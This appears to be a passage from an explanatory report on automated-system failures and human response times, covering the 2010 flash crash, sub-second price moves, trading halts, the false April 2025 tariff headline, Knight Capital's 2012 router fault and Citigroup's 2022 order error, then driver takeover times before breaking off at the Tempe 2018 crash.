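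At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against losses on shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed of Kansas, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and it sold the contracts in about 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

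The first buyers probably included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second and rarely hold large positions for long. These firms built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. The E-Mini fell about 3% in those four minutes, and SPY fell with it.

In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their holdings. They were mostly passing the same contracts to one another. The price dropped another 1.7%, and the value of outstanding buy orders fell to about $58 million, under 1% of its morning level.

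At 2:45:28 CME's software paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Shares took longer to start recovering. The Dow lost 573 points in the five minutes to 2:47, which left it 9.16% below the previous day's close, according to the SEC. By 3:00 most shares had returned to reasonable prices, and the main indices ended the day about 3% down.

### How the selling sped up

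The sell program used trading volume as a guide to how much the market could absorb. This usually works, but it fails when the same contracts change hands repeatedly, because volume then rises without any new buyer who wants to keep them. The feedback ran as follows:

1. The program sold contracts, and high-frequency traders bought many of them.
2. Those traders wanted to hold only a few thousand contracts, so they resold them, often to each other.
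3. Volume rose, so the program sold faster.
4. Arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold SPY or individual shares, whose prices then fell too.
5. Other buyers saw prices dropping everywhere and held back, so each further sale moved the price more.

A simple model shows how much the second step matters:

contracts sold next minute = 0.09 × (other volume + *k* × contracts sold this minute)

*k* is the number of times each contract from the program changes hands within the minute, including the first sale. Suppose other trading amounts to 20,000 contracts a minute. If every buyer keeps what they buy, *k* is 1 and the program's selling rate settles at about 1,980 contracts a minute. At *k* = 5 it settles at about 3,270, and at *k* = 10 it settles at 18,000. Once *k* exceeds 1/0.09, or about 11, the rate never settles, and each minute's sales cause larger sales in the next.

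These inputs are hypothetical, and the staff summary gives no value for *k*. But during the 14-second burst, high-frequency traders traded about 135 contracts for each one they added to their holdings, which shows that volume can be a poor measure of demand.

### What a five-second pause could do

Duffy (2010), CME's executive chairman, told a Senate committee that the E-Mini fell 12.75 points in about half a second as several participants sold a total of 1,100 contracts. For less than a millisecond, the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell widened from its usual quarter of a point to 6.5 points. CME's pause then took effect.

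CME designed the pause to deal with stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. One sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders but could not complete a trade (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011).

An average reader gets through about 20 words in five seconds, so nobody diagnosed the problem during the pause. But five seconds is 500,000 times as long as a 10-microsecond trading race, so trading programs had time to recalculate and place new orders. The pause also stopped traders from passing contracts around, and it let offers to buy build up in the order book before new sales could use them up. The gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal afterwards, according to CFTC staff findings reported by FIA, the futures industry's trade association.

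The pause probably helped, because the price had fallen continuously until then and steadied as soon as trading resumed. But the price might have turned anyway, since a fall of more than 5% in under five minutes attracts bargain hunters. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but doubted that five seconds would always be enough.

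### When each firm paused by itself

Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had their own automatic pauses, which stopped their trading programs when prices moved beyond set limits so that staff could check what was happening. At about 2:45 p.m., many of these programs stopped at the same time.

Staff at each firm then had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error, whether the firm had exceeded its risk limits, and whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave it with half of a deal. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Many firms stopped trading altogether. Others went back to trading by hand but could keep up with only some stocks, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

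CME's pause had stopped both buyers and sellers, but the firms' own pauses removed many buyers while other people's sell orders kept arriving. An ordinary market order trades at the best price available, however bad. In some shares the only prices left were *stub quotes*, placeholders that dealers post to meet a duty to quote, so some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. According to the SEC, more than a quarter of exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments and trade like shares, temporarily lost over half their price.

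Everyone could see at once that prices were moving strangely. Most of the delay came from working out why and deciding whether to trade, which took about 15 minutes. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator agreed to cancel over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 and let the rest stand. Traders later said that not knowing which trades would be cancelled had made them less willing to buy, so this uncertainty also delayed the recovery.

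### The dispute over causes

In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". Explanations of the crash differ mainly in how much weight they give to the sell program, the high-frequency traders, a manipulator in London and the structure of the market.

CME defended the fund company, arguing that the 75,000 contracts were a legitimate hedge, made up only 1.3% of the day's volume, and came after market sentiment had already turned negative (quoted in the blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010). But total volume is a poor measure of a sale's impact when traders keep passing the same contracts back and forth. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were selling to change their lasting positions sold over 80,000 contracts net, while investors who were buying for the same reason bought about 50,000. The program sold 35,000 contracts in that time, which was about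 two-fifths of this selling and more than the gap of roughly 30,000 between the two groups.

The program alone does not explain the fall. It sold those 35,000 contracts at roughly 2,700 a minute as prices fell, and the other 40,000 at about 6,700 a minute as prices rose. The return of buyers mattered more than the program's speed. The evidence suggests that the large sale set off a fall in an already thin market, and that the same program might not have caused a crash on another day.

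Themis Trading, a broker, blamed high-frequency traders for the circular trading that made the program sell so fast. It said they traded 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44, a third of the total, and inferred that about 424,000 contracts changed hands in those three minutes. At its 9% target, the program would have sold about 38,000 of them, more than it sold in the whole 13 minutes to 2:45. Either the program fell behind its target, or the count includes both the buyer's and the seller's side of each trade. Themis's explanation is plausible, but these numbers don't show how much the circular trading sped up the program's selling. In 2014 the CFTC published a finding that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others.

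Regulators first publicly connected Navinder Sarao with the crash in April 2015, nearly five years later. American prosecutors charged him that month with *spoofing*, which means placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. Sarao traded from his parents' house in west London. Shortly before the crash, he had sell orders worth about $200 million in the E-Mini, and his software replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. The CFTC considered him "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance of orders. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to wire fraud and spoofing, but the plea did not settle whether he caused the crash. His orders came to about a twentieth of the sell program's value, and he had been spoofing since 2009 without a similar result. They may still have discouraged buyers when few were left.

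Fragmentation is another possible cause. American shares trade on many exchanges, so orders can move elsewhere when one exchange slows trading in a share. The New York Stock Exchange had been slowing trading unusually often since about 1:00. Some of its prices also reached the shared data feed minutes late, while firms with a direct connection saw current ones. The regulators' staff did not consider data delays a primary cause, but they found that doubts about the data had influenced traders. Fragmentation helps explain the penny trades in individual shares, but not the first fall in the E-Mini, which trades only on CME.

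### Price moves that last less than a second

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, 2012) searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for crashes and spikes much shorter than the flash crash. They counted an event when a price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in all, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 events, or roughly a dozen per trading day. Events lasting 100 to 200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as those lasting 900 to 1,000.

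The sizes of events longer than a second followed a power law, a pattern in which larger events become rarer at a regular rate. The pattern broke down when the researchers included shorter events. They placed the change at about 650 milliseconds for crashes, roughly the time a chess grandmaster takes to see that her king is in checkmate, and about 950 milliseconds for spikes. They inferred that below these durations people no longer take part and the market enters an "all-machine phase".

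Their model gives a possible reason for the frequent jumps. Each of *N* traders watches the last *m* price movements and follows whichever of its strategies has worked best recently. The market has 2^(*m*+1) distinct strategies, and the key ratio is:

*η* = 2^(*m*+1) ÷ *N*

If fast programs look at only three movements, there are 16 strategies. With 100 traders, *η* is 0.16, so about six traders share each strategy on average and tend to buy or sell together. In this crowded market, doubling the number of traders doubles the typical price swing. When *η* is well above 1, doubling the number of traders multiplies the swing by only about 1.4, the square root of two. The model reproduces the general pattern, but the researchers did not observe which strategies real traders used. They invited other explanations and said that choosing between them might require data on who made each trade.

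Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, tested one alternative, which is that a single large order can cause a rapid series of trades by itself. Suppose the order book holds twelve offers of 100 shares each, at rising prices from $100.00 to $100.90. A person who clicks once to buy 1,200 shares at any price causes twelve trades and a 0.9% rise within milliseconds. A person started these trades, even though they happened faster than anyone could react.

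The researchers found 5,529 events among S&P 500 companies in 2007 and 2008 and looked for the largest single jump in the best available price during each, which they attributed to a single large order. In 57% of crashes and 60% of spikes, one jump was at least 0.5%. They base their main claim on this result, that one order accounts for the largest part of the move in at least 60% of events. But the average crash was about 1.4% and the average spike about 1.5%, so a 0.5% jump may be only a third of the move. Their stricter test is more convincing. In 40% of crashes and 45% of spikes, a single jump met the 0.8% threshold.

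Their data recorded times only to the second, so they had to spread trades evenly within each second and extend the time limit to two seconds. They also could not identify traders, and a large order could have come from a program or a person. Their results undermine the use of speed as evidence that machines caused these events, but don't show that people did.

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) repeated the analysis in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, using much finer timestamps for 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 2021. Larger price jumps tended to follow less trading, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened before events began. Both findings suggest a temporary shortage of standing offers, often because traders had cancelled theirs. Most events came just after the main session opened at 9:30 or closed at 4:00, when the order book is filling or emptying.

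| | Johnson and colleagues | Braun and colleagues | Henrichs and colleagues | Henrichs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2006–2011 | 2007–2008 | 2014 | 2021 |
| Shares | Many, on several exchanges | 478 companies | 100 | 100 |
| Longest event counted | 1.5 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Events | 18,520 | 5,529 | 526 | 1,461 |
| Explanation favoured | Crowded machine strategies | Large single orders | Thin liquidity | Thin liquidity |

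The near-tripling between 2014 and 2021 is not good evidence of a trend. Only 81 shares appear in both samples, and 444 of the 2021 events occurred in American Airlines shares on 28 January, during a short squeeze, in which investors who had bet against the share rushed to buy it back. Without those events, the 2021 total is 1,017. Data from two separate years also can't show what happened between them, and the 2007–2008 sample is not directly comparable because it covers a financial crisis and a wider range of companies.

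Large orders, crowded strategies and thin order books can also occur together. In each case the move finishes before anyone can intervene, so the disagreement about causes matters mainly for prevention. A price limit would contain a careless large order, while a more varied mix of strategies would help against crowding. Some prices are also slow to recover. Braun and colleagues found that about a quarter had almost recovered after one trade, but about 30% had regained less than a fifth of the move after 100 trades.

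### Price limits and 24 August 2015

A *circuit breaker* is a preset rule that automatically halts activity when a measured limit is crossed. The United States had market-wide breakers in 2010, but the fall was not large enough to trigger them. In June the SEC approved a trial of breakers for individual shares, which paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

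This kind of breaker acts only after the bad price has occurred. The system that replaced it, *limit up/limit down*, blocks trades outside a moving price band. If a share has averaged $50 over the past five minutes and its band is 5%, it can trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. If the price falls to the lower limit, trading can continue inside the band for 15 seconds. If buyers don't return in that time, the exchanges pause trading in the share for five minutes. These limits would have prevented the penny trades of 2010.

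The main test of the pauses came on Monday 24 August 2015, amid a worldwide sell-off that began in China. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that before the stock market opened, SPY had fallen more than 5% and the E-Mini had reached the 5% limit below which it could not trade. Trading was then halted 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these halts, 1,058 were in just 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds, which were each halted more than three times on average.

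Dealers value a fund by adding up the prices of the shares it holds. That morning, safeguards against a collapse kept nearly half of the funds' underlying shares on the New York Stock Exchange from opening on time. Without those prices, dealers could not judge what a fund was worth or safely offset a purchase of it, so they had good reason to hold back while investors kept selling. SEC staff also blamed market orders, which sell at any price, according to Financial Advisor. Unopened shares cannot be the whole explanation, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was also volatile even though all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time.

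Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015) at BlackRock, which sells many such funds, called the day the first real chance to assess the reforms and noted that the market worked for most of the day. About 80% of exchange-traded products had no halts. For the rest, the limits had much the same weakness as the firms' private pauses in 2010, because a halt in one place deprived traders elsewhere of prices they needed. Five minutes may be enough to check one fund, but a dealer responsible for hundreds can't reassess them all while new halts keep coming.

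Halting the whole market avoids that problem, but traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it and so trigger it. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes when its main index of large companies fell 5% and closed the market for the day when it fell 7%. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities suspended the rule. The narrow gap between the limits probably encouraged the rush to sell, so the episode is stronger evidence against that design than against pauses in general.

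### Trading in batches

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed that exchanges use frequent batch auctions in normal trading as well as in a crisis. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at one price. If buyers are willing to pay $10.00 or more for 500 shares and sellers offer 500 at $10.00 or less, all 500 trade at $10.00, regardless of which orders arrived first.

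Holding auctions every 100 milliseconds removes most of the reward for speed. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rivals benefits only if news arrives in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, which is one ten-thousandth of the interval between auctions. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, who measured the London trading races, estimated that eliminating such races would reduce investors' costs for immediate trades by 17%.

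Batch auctions would do less for an event like the flash crash. A tenth of a second is less than half a simple human reaction time, so people still could not intervene, and an auction with few buyers still produces a low price. A program that ignored price would keep selling in every batch. CME's pause worked somewhat like a single five-second batch, but it came when offers to buy had nearly run out. Regular five-second auctions would slow every trade, and arbitrageurs could not be sure of completing both halves of a deal. An exchange that adopted batches when its rivals did not could also lose customers to them. Five-second auctions are workable, since Taiwan's stock exchange used them before it chose to change to continuous trading in March 2020.

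A simpler approach is to delay every order slightly. In 2016 American regulators allowed a new exchange to add a delay of 350 microseconds by passing orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre. Johnson (2017), in *To slow, or not to slow*, warned that nobody knew how such delays would affect the system of connected exchanges. He gave an example from one share, in which delayed reports arrived in bunches just before abrupt price changes. Programs may have caused the changes by mistaking the bunches for a burst of new activity. A single example cannot establish the cause, and those delays were accidental and predated the new exchange.

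### The false tariff headline of 7 April 2025

All these remedies deal with orders and prices, but an error can also enter a market as news. On the morning of 7 April 2025, share prices were falling because of President Trump's new tariffs. A Fox News presenter asked Trump's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, whether the president would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that the president would decide what he would decide (Fox Business, *CNBC issues on-air correction after pushing viral falsehood about Trump tariff 'pause'*). About two hours later, Hammer Capital, an X account with about 800 followers, posted that Trump was considering the pause for every country except China. Euronews (2025) found no earlier version of the claim.

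Walter Bloomberg, a much larger account with no connection to the Bloomberg news agency, then repeated the claim to its 850,000 followers. This happened about a minute after the first post according to Michigan Public (2025), and two minutes after according to PolitiFact. The table combines these reports with the fuller timeline from The Donut (2025) and the time of the first headline from Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*.

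| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 | Start of a ten-minute period in which S&P 500 companies gain $2.4 trillion in value |
| About 10:10 | The false headline begins to circulate on X |
| 10:14 | CNBC presenters mention the claim as unconfirmed; ForexLive, a market news site, warns that its source is unclear |
| 10:18 | CNBC shows the claim in an on-screen banner without a source; the ten-minute period ends |
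| 10:20 | Reuters publishes the claim and cites CNBC |
| 10:26 | CNBC corrects it on air after speaking to White House officials |
| 10:41 | The whole $2.4 trillion gain has gone |

Reuters did not cause the initial rise, because it published its headline two minutes after that rise ended. CNBC's banner appeared in the last minute of the rise. The posts on X, and traders who passed them on, probably caused most of it. The rise may have begun slightly before the first known post. If so, either some early buying had another cause or the claim was already circulating elsewhere.

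The price rise then helped the error spread. CNBC's presenters mentioned the claim while trying to explain a sudden rally, and the network told NBC News that it had aired unconfirmed information while "chasing the news of the market moves in real-time". Reuters in turn relied on CNBC. An audience could easily have taken the X post, the rally, the television banner and the Reuters story as four separate signs that the news was true, although all four may have come from one misreading of an interview.

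Wealth Professional cites a Wall Street Journal report that the headlines set off high-frequency trading. None of these accounts gives the share of trading that came from programs, and ten minutes is long enough for people to trade too. ForexLive questioned the claim within about four minutes, but CNBC's correction took about 16 because reporters had to reach someone who could confirm or deny it. Prices took another 15 minutes to lose the rest of the gain.

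Price limits could not have separated this error from genuine news. The market-wide breakers respond only to falls, so they did not apply when the S&P 500 rose by more than 7%, according to Fortune (2025). Two days later Trump announced a real 90-day pause, as Sherman (2025) records, and the index ended that day up 9.5%. A limit strict enough to block the rally caused by the error would also have blocked this one.

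## Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unintended trading

On Wednesday 1 August 2012, a single firm, Knight Capital, caused a smaller disturbance than the flash crash, in which many firms' programs had reacted to one another. Knight, a New Jersey broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares, bought and sold 397 million shares that nobody had ordered. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the trading and lost over $460 million. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled the regulator's case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

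### How retired code came back into use

Knight's router, SMARS, divided each customer's order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. An order for 500 shares might become five child orders of 100. The router ran on eight servers.

Until 2003, Knight used a router function called Power Peg. A counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped Power Peg when the order was full. Knight left the code on its servers after it stopped using the function. In 2005, engineers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code but did not retest Power Peg, so nobody discovered that it would no longer stop when an order was full.

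In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to open on 1 August. Its engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes-or-no marker that determines which code handles an order. From 27 July they installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring it.

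Installing the code in stages gave no protection because the fault could not appear until the exchange's program opened. When eligible orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg. For an order of 500 shares, this server could buy the 500 and then keep buying. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the order was filled but did not pass this to the router.

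### The morning of 1 August

The first signs came at about 8:01 a.m., when the router began to process some orders for pre-market trading. By the time the market opened at 9:30, an internal system had sent a group of staff 97 emails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived.

At 9:30 the eighth server began sending child orders without limit. Senior staff saw large positions building up on their monitoring screen at the opening. Some New York Stock Exchange officials also noticed the strange orders (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012, *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch*). Shares in Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14 (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*). The prices of 37 stocks moved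 more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of all trading in them.

Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the router stayed connected to the market. One attempted fix spread the fault to the other seven servers. The orders stopped at about 10:15.

| | Total | Average per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Customer orders handled by Power Peg | 212 | |
| Child orders sent | Millions | |
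| Trades | Over 4 million | 89,000 |
| Shares traded | 397 million | 8.8 million |
| Stocks affected | 154 | |
| Unwanted positions at the end | $6.65 billion | $148 million |
| Loss | $461.1 million | $10.2 million |

Each customer order led to nearly 19,000 trades on average. In the unwanted positions, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold short $3.15 billion in 74 others. It did not own the shares it sold short and would have to buy them back. The averages are calculated from the SEC's totals and Knight's final figure for the loss, which Wagner gives.

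Knight's loss averaged $10.2 million a minute, or about $171,000 a second, but this is only a rough guide to what a faster response would have saved. The steady-rate formula assumes that errors occur at a constant rate, and Knight's attempted fix probably sped them up. The final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later disposed of the shares.

The damage continued after Knight stopped the router. Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million, more than its $289 million revenue for the previous quarter, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). Its shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days. A group of investors put in $400 million to save the firm, but customers continued to trade less with it beyond the first few days after the error, as Fortune's *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* (2012) reports. The following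 year Knight merged with Getco, one of those investors.

### How the first remedy spread the fault

The staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Restoring a version that worked the day before is often a sensible first response to a software fault, but it is safe only if that version can handle the orders now arriving. Customers were still sending orders for the new program, and without the new code, the reused flag on those orders started Power Peg on those seven servers too.

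If Knight's system distributed orders evenly, this change raised the share of flagged orders reaching the faulty code from one in eight to all of them. The SEC does not give the time of the change or estimate how much it added to the loss.

The emails named both the router and Power Peg, so they could have pointed the engineers to the right cause, but nobody used them for diagnosis after the opening either. Another clue was that seven servers were behaving properly. Staff could see this only by comparing the servers, and their main monitoring tool tracked the firm's positions rather than each server's output.

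### Why 45 minutes passed

Human reaction speed made almost no difference to the loss. At the average rate, Knight would have lost about $36,000 during a simple human reaction time of 213 milliseconds. Senior staff saw the positions at the opening, so nearly all of the 45 minutes was response time.

The problem was hard to diagnose partly because the unwanted positions collected in a holding account, the 33 Account, that also received positions from other sources. Staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted positions were coming from. Knight's monitoring tool, PMON, sent no automatic alerts, so a person had to spot trouble, and it did not show the limit for each account. It also fell behind when trading was heavy and gave inaccurate reports that morning.

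The staff could have stopped the router without knowing the cause, as long as they knew it was building up billions of dollars of positions that no customer had asked for. But Knight had no procedure telling technology staff when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, so they tried to repair it while it was still trading. The SEC's findings do not show how much of the delay was spent finding the cause rather than deciding whether to disconnect. Diagnosis probably took most of the time, but it was so expensive because Knight had not decided in advance to stop the system before investigating.

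Disconnecting would have left some customers' orders unfilled, since the router handled at least 1% of American share trading, but this was unlikely to cost Knight anything close to the $10 million a minute it was losing. Diagnosing the problem earlier would have saved even more. If someone had acted on the first email, Knight would have had 89 minutes to find the missing code before the market opened.

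### What the market access rule already required

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers with electronic access to exchanges to check their own and their customers' orders automatically before sending them. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), and most of it applied to Knight from July 2011.

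The SEC's proposal for the rule, published that January, described errors that people had failed to catch. In 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Japan meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares for one yen each. In 2009 an exchange sent Southwest Securities, an American broker, warnings that another firm trading through the broker had gone far over its credit limit. Southwest did not respond in time, and the trading continued for the rest of the day.

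The SEC also calculated what a fast program could do before anyone noticed a fault. If it repeatedly sent orders for 300 shares at $20 each, at 1,000 orders a second, a two-minute delay in detection would allow:

1,000 orders/s × 120 s × 300 shares × $20 = $720 million of orders

The rule therefore requires automatic controls that block orders before they reach the market. They must stop orders that would take a customer, or the whole firm, over a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders that look wrong because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must review its controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

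Knight had several controls, but they were in the wrong places or could not stop an order:

- The systems that passed orders to the router checked for mistakes, but the router itself did not compare the orders it sent with those it received.
- A limit on prices did not apply to the 212 customer orders because Knight had received them before the opening.
- Some trading groups had position limits, but these ignored orders that had not yet traded, and the firm had no overall capital threshold that could block new orders.
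- The 33 Account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing happened automatically when its positions exceeded it.

Suppose Knight had set the 33 Account's limit at $100 million, fifty times the actual figure, and made the router stop when the account reached it. At the average rate:

time to reach the limit = $100 million ÷ $148 million per minute = 0.68 minutes, or about 41 seconds

Knight lost about 6.9% of the value of its unwanted positions ($461.1 million ÷ $6.65 billion). At the same percentage, it would have lost $6.9 million on a $100 million position. Its actual $2 million limit would have stopped the router in under a second, with a loss of about $140,000. Both losses would probably have been smaller than these estimates, because Knight's own trading moved prices further as the positions grew. Once the router had stopped, the engineers could have taken all day to diagnose the problem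 without adding to the positions.

These figures assume that the limit works instantly and counts orders still waiting to trade. A limit that relied on PMON's delayed reports would have let more through. A very low limit could also interrupt legitimate business, since the account held several kinds of position. For this fault, a better check would have compared the shares traded with the shares the customer had ordered. It could have stopped the router at the first excess trade, whatever its value.

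Knight had already had a related failure in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to produce live price quotes, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could also send wrong orders. Its compliance review had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) fined the firm $12 million in the agency's first case under its market access rule.

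### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

A later case in London shows how well such limits work when a firm has many of them. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. At 8:54 a.m. the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of their value. Each unit was worth roughly $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes how the order passed through the bank's systems.

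The trader checked the value, but a data feed was down and the software used a default price of −1. The screen therefore showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, which traders cannot override, but most came from soft blocks, and the trader overrode all of those at once. A final box showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

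| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped the largest orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic checks suspended orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

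Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value. The bank still sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader intended, and lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% in the first five minutes of selling. The bank would probably have sold far more if the trader had not chosen an algorithm that spread the sale over the day.

The trader noticed the mistake at 9:07, a little over ten minutes after selling began, when another screen showed an unexpected and fast-growing position. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the order and succeeded at 9:10:30. Unlike Knight's engineers, the trader could find the cause quickly by looking back at the order, so detection took up about three-quarters of the time between the start of selling and the cancellation.

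Two teams should have been the first to notice the problem. One was covering for colleagues on leave and did not pass on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. While the market fell, it called other trading desks and searched news services for an explanation. The second team's software had filtered out most of the alerts. That team emailed the first team at 9:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

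The main missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the bank had not extended it to London. The $2 billion block on individual stocks removed only the largest orders and let the rest through, even though 58 oversized orders in one basket were good evidence that the whole basket was wrong.

Other limits had become looser over time. Until March 2020, trading in a share was suspended if its price moved 5%. Staff then raised that threshold to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for two years. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large British financial firms, also reports that traders in another part of the business changed a limit on order value 985 times in about 14 months without the required approval.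 The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million.

Within two weeks the bank had added the $4 billion block in London, cut the limit for each stock to $250 million and returned the price limit to 5%. The new block would have stopped the whole $444 billion basket. A mistaken basket of $3.9 billion, 67 times what the trader wanted to sell, could still get through. Stopping it would then depend on the limits for individual stocks and on someone reading the warnings.

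## Automated cars that hand decisions to people: Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2025

Knight's engineers and Citigroup's trader had minutes to work out what had gone wrong. A driver who has to take over from a car's software has far less time, because at 70 miles an hour the car travels 31 metres every second. Many automated cars still depend on people. In most of them, a person in the driver's seat must resume driving when the software reaches its limits. Driverless taxis have nobody in that seat, so they send requests for help to office staff who also assist other cars.

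### How long a driver needs to take over

*Takeover time* is the time a person needs to resume control after an automated system fails or prompts them to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compared average takeover times from 129 studies of automation at "level 2" or higher. At level 2, software steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises.

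On average, drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when they had practised a takeover earlier in the same experiment. Holding a phone or doing a task that required their eyes slowed them. Age had no consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues also found that the average takeover time and the spread rose together, so conditions that slow the typical driver also tend to make some drivers very slow.

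The time drivers take to resume control can vary widely even when nothing is wrong. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied unhurried handovers in a driving simulator. The 26 drivers, aged 20 to 52, took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control at a simulated 70 miles an hour, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. The car would travel about 60 metres in the shortest of those times and about 800 metres in the longest. Drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly, and their times varied more.

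The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that the researchers advised designers to plan for the whole range of takeover times, not only the average. The advice matters most for a system that many people use. If a carmaker's customers are asked to take over 10,000 times a day and respond in the time allowed in 99% of cases, they still fail to do so 100 times a day.

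These times also measure only part of what a driver has to do. A driver can grab the wheel in two seconds without knowing whether the next lane is free or how fast the car behind is approaching. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the comparison of 129 studies measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well they then drove. In one set of simulator tests, drivers who got less warning reacted sooner but handled the situation worse.

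UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules for Europe and many other countries, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver does something else. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must bring itself to a stop. It must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins stopping, unless something has failed severely. Amendments that took effect in 2023 raised the maximum speed for these systems to 130 kilometres an hour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022). At that speed, a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds.

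Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver took more than twice that long. But nobody had told those drivers to hurry, and urgency shortens takeover times, so the result doesn't show that 10 seconds is too short in an emergency. The regulation also removes one cause of delay. According to UNECE, when the car issues its request, it must switch off any built-in screen the driver is using for something else, though it can't switch off a phone in the driver's hand.

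More importantly, the software keeps driving during those 10 seconds and stops the car if nobody responds. Britain's nuclear regulator similarly requires automatic systems to keep a plant safe until its operators are ready. The test car in Tempe had no equivalent protection.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own software, which did all the driving on mapped routes while an operator in the driver's seat watched for trouble. Uber's procedures required her to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake.

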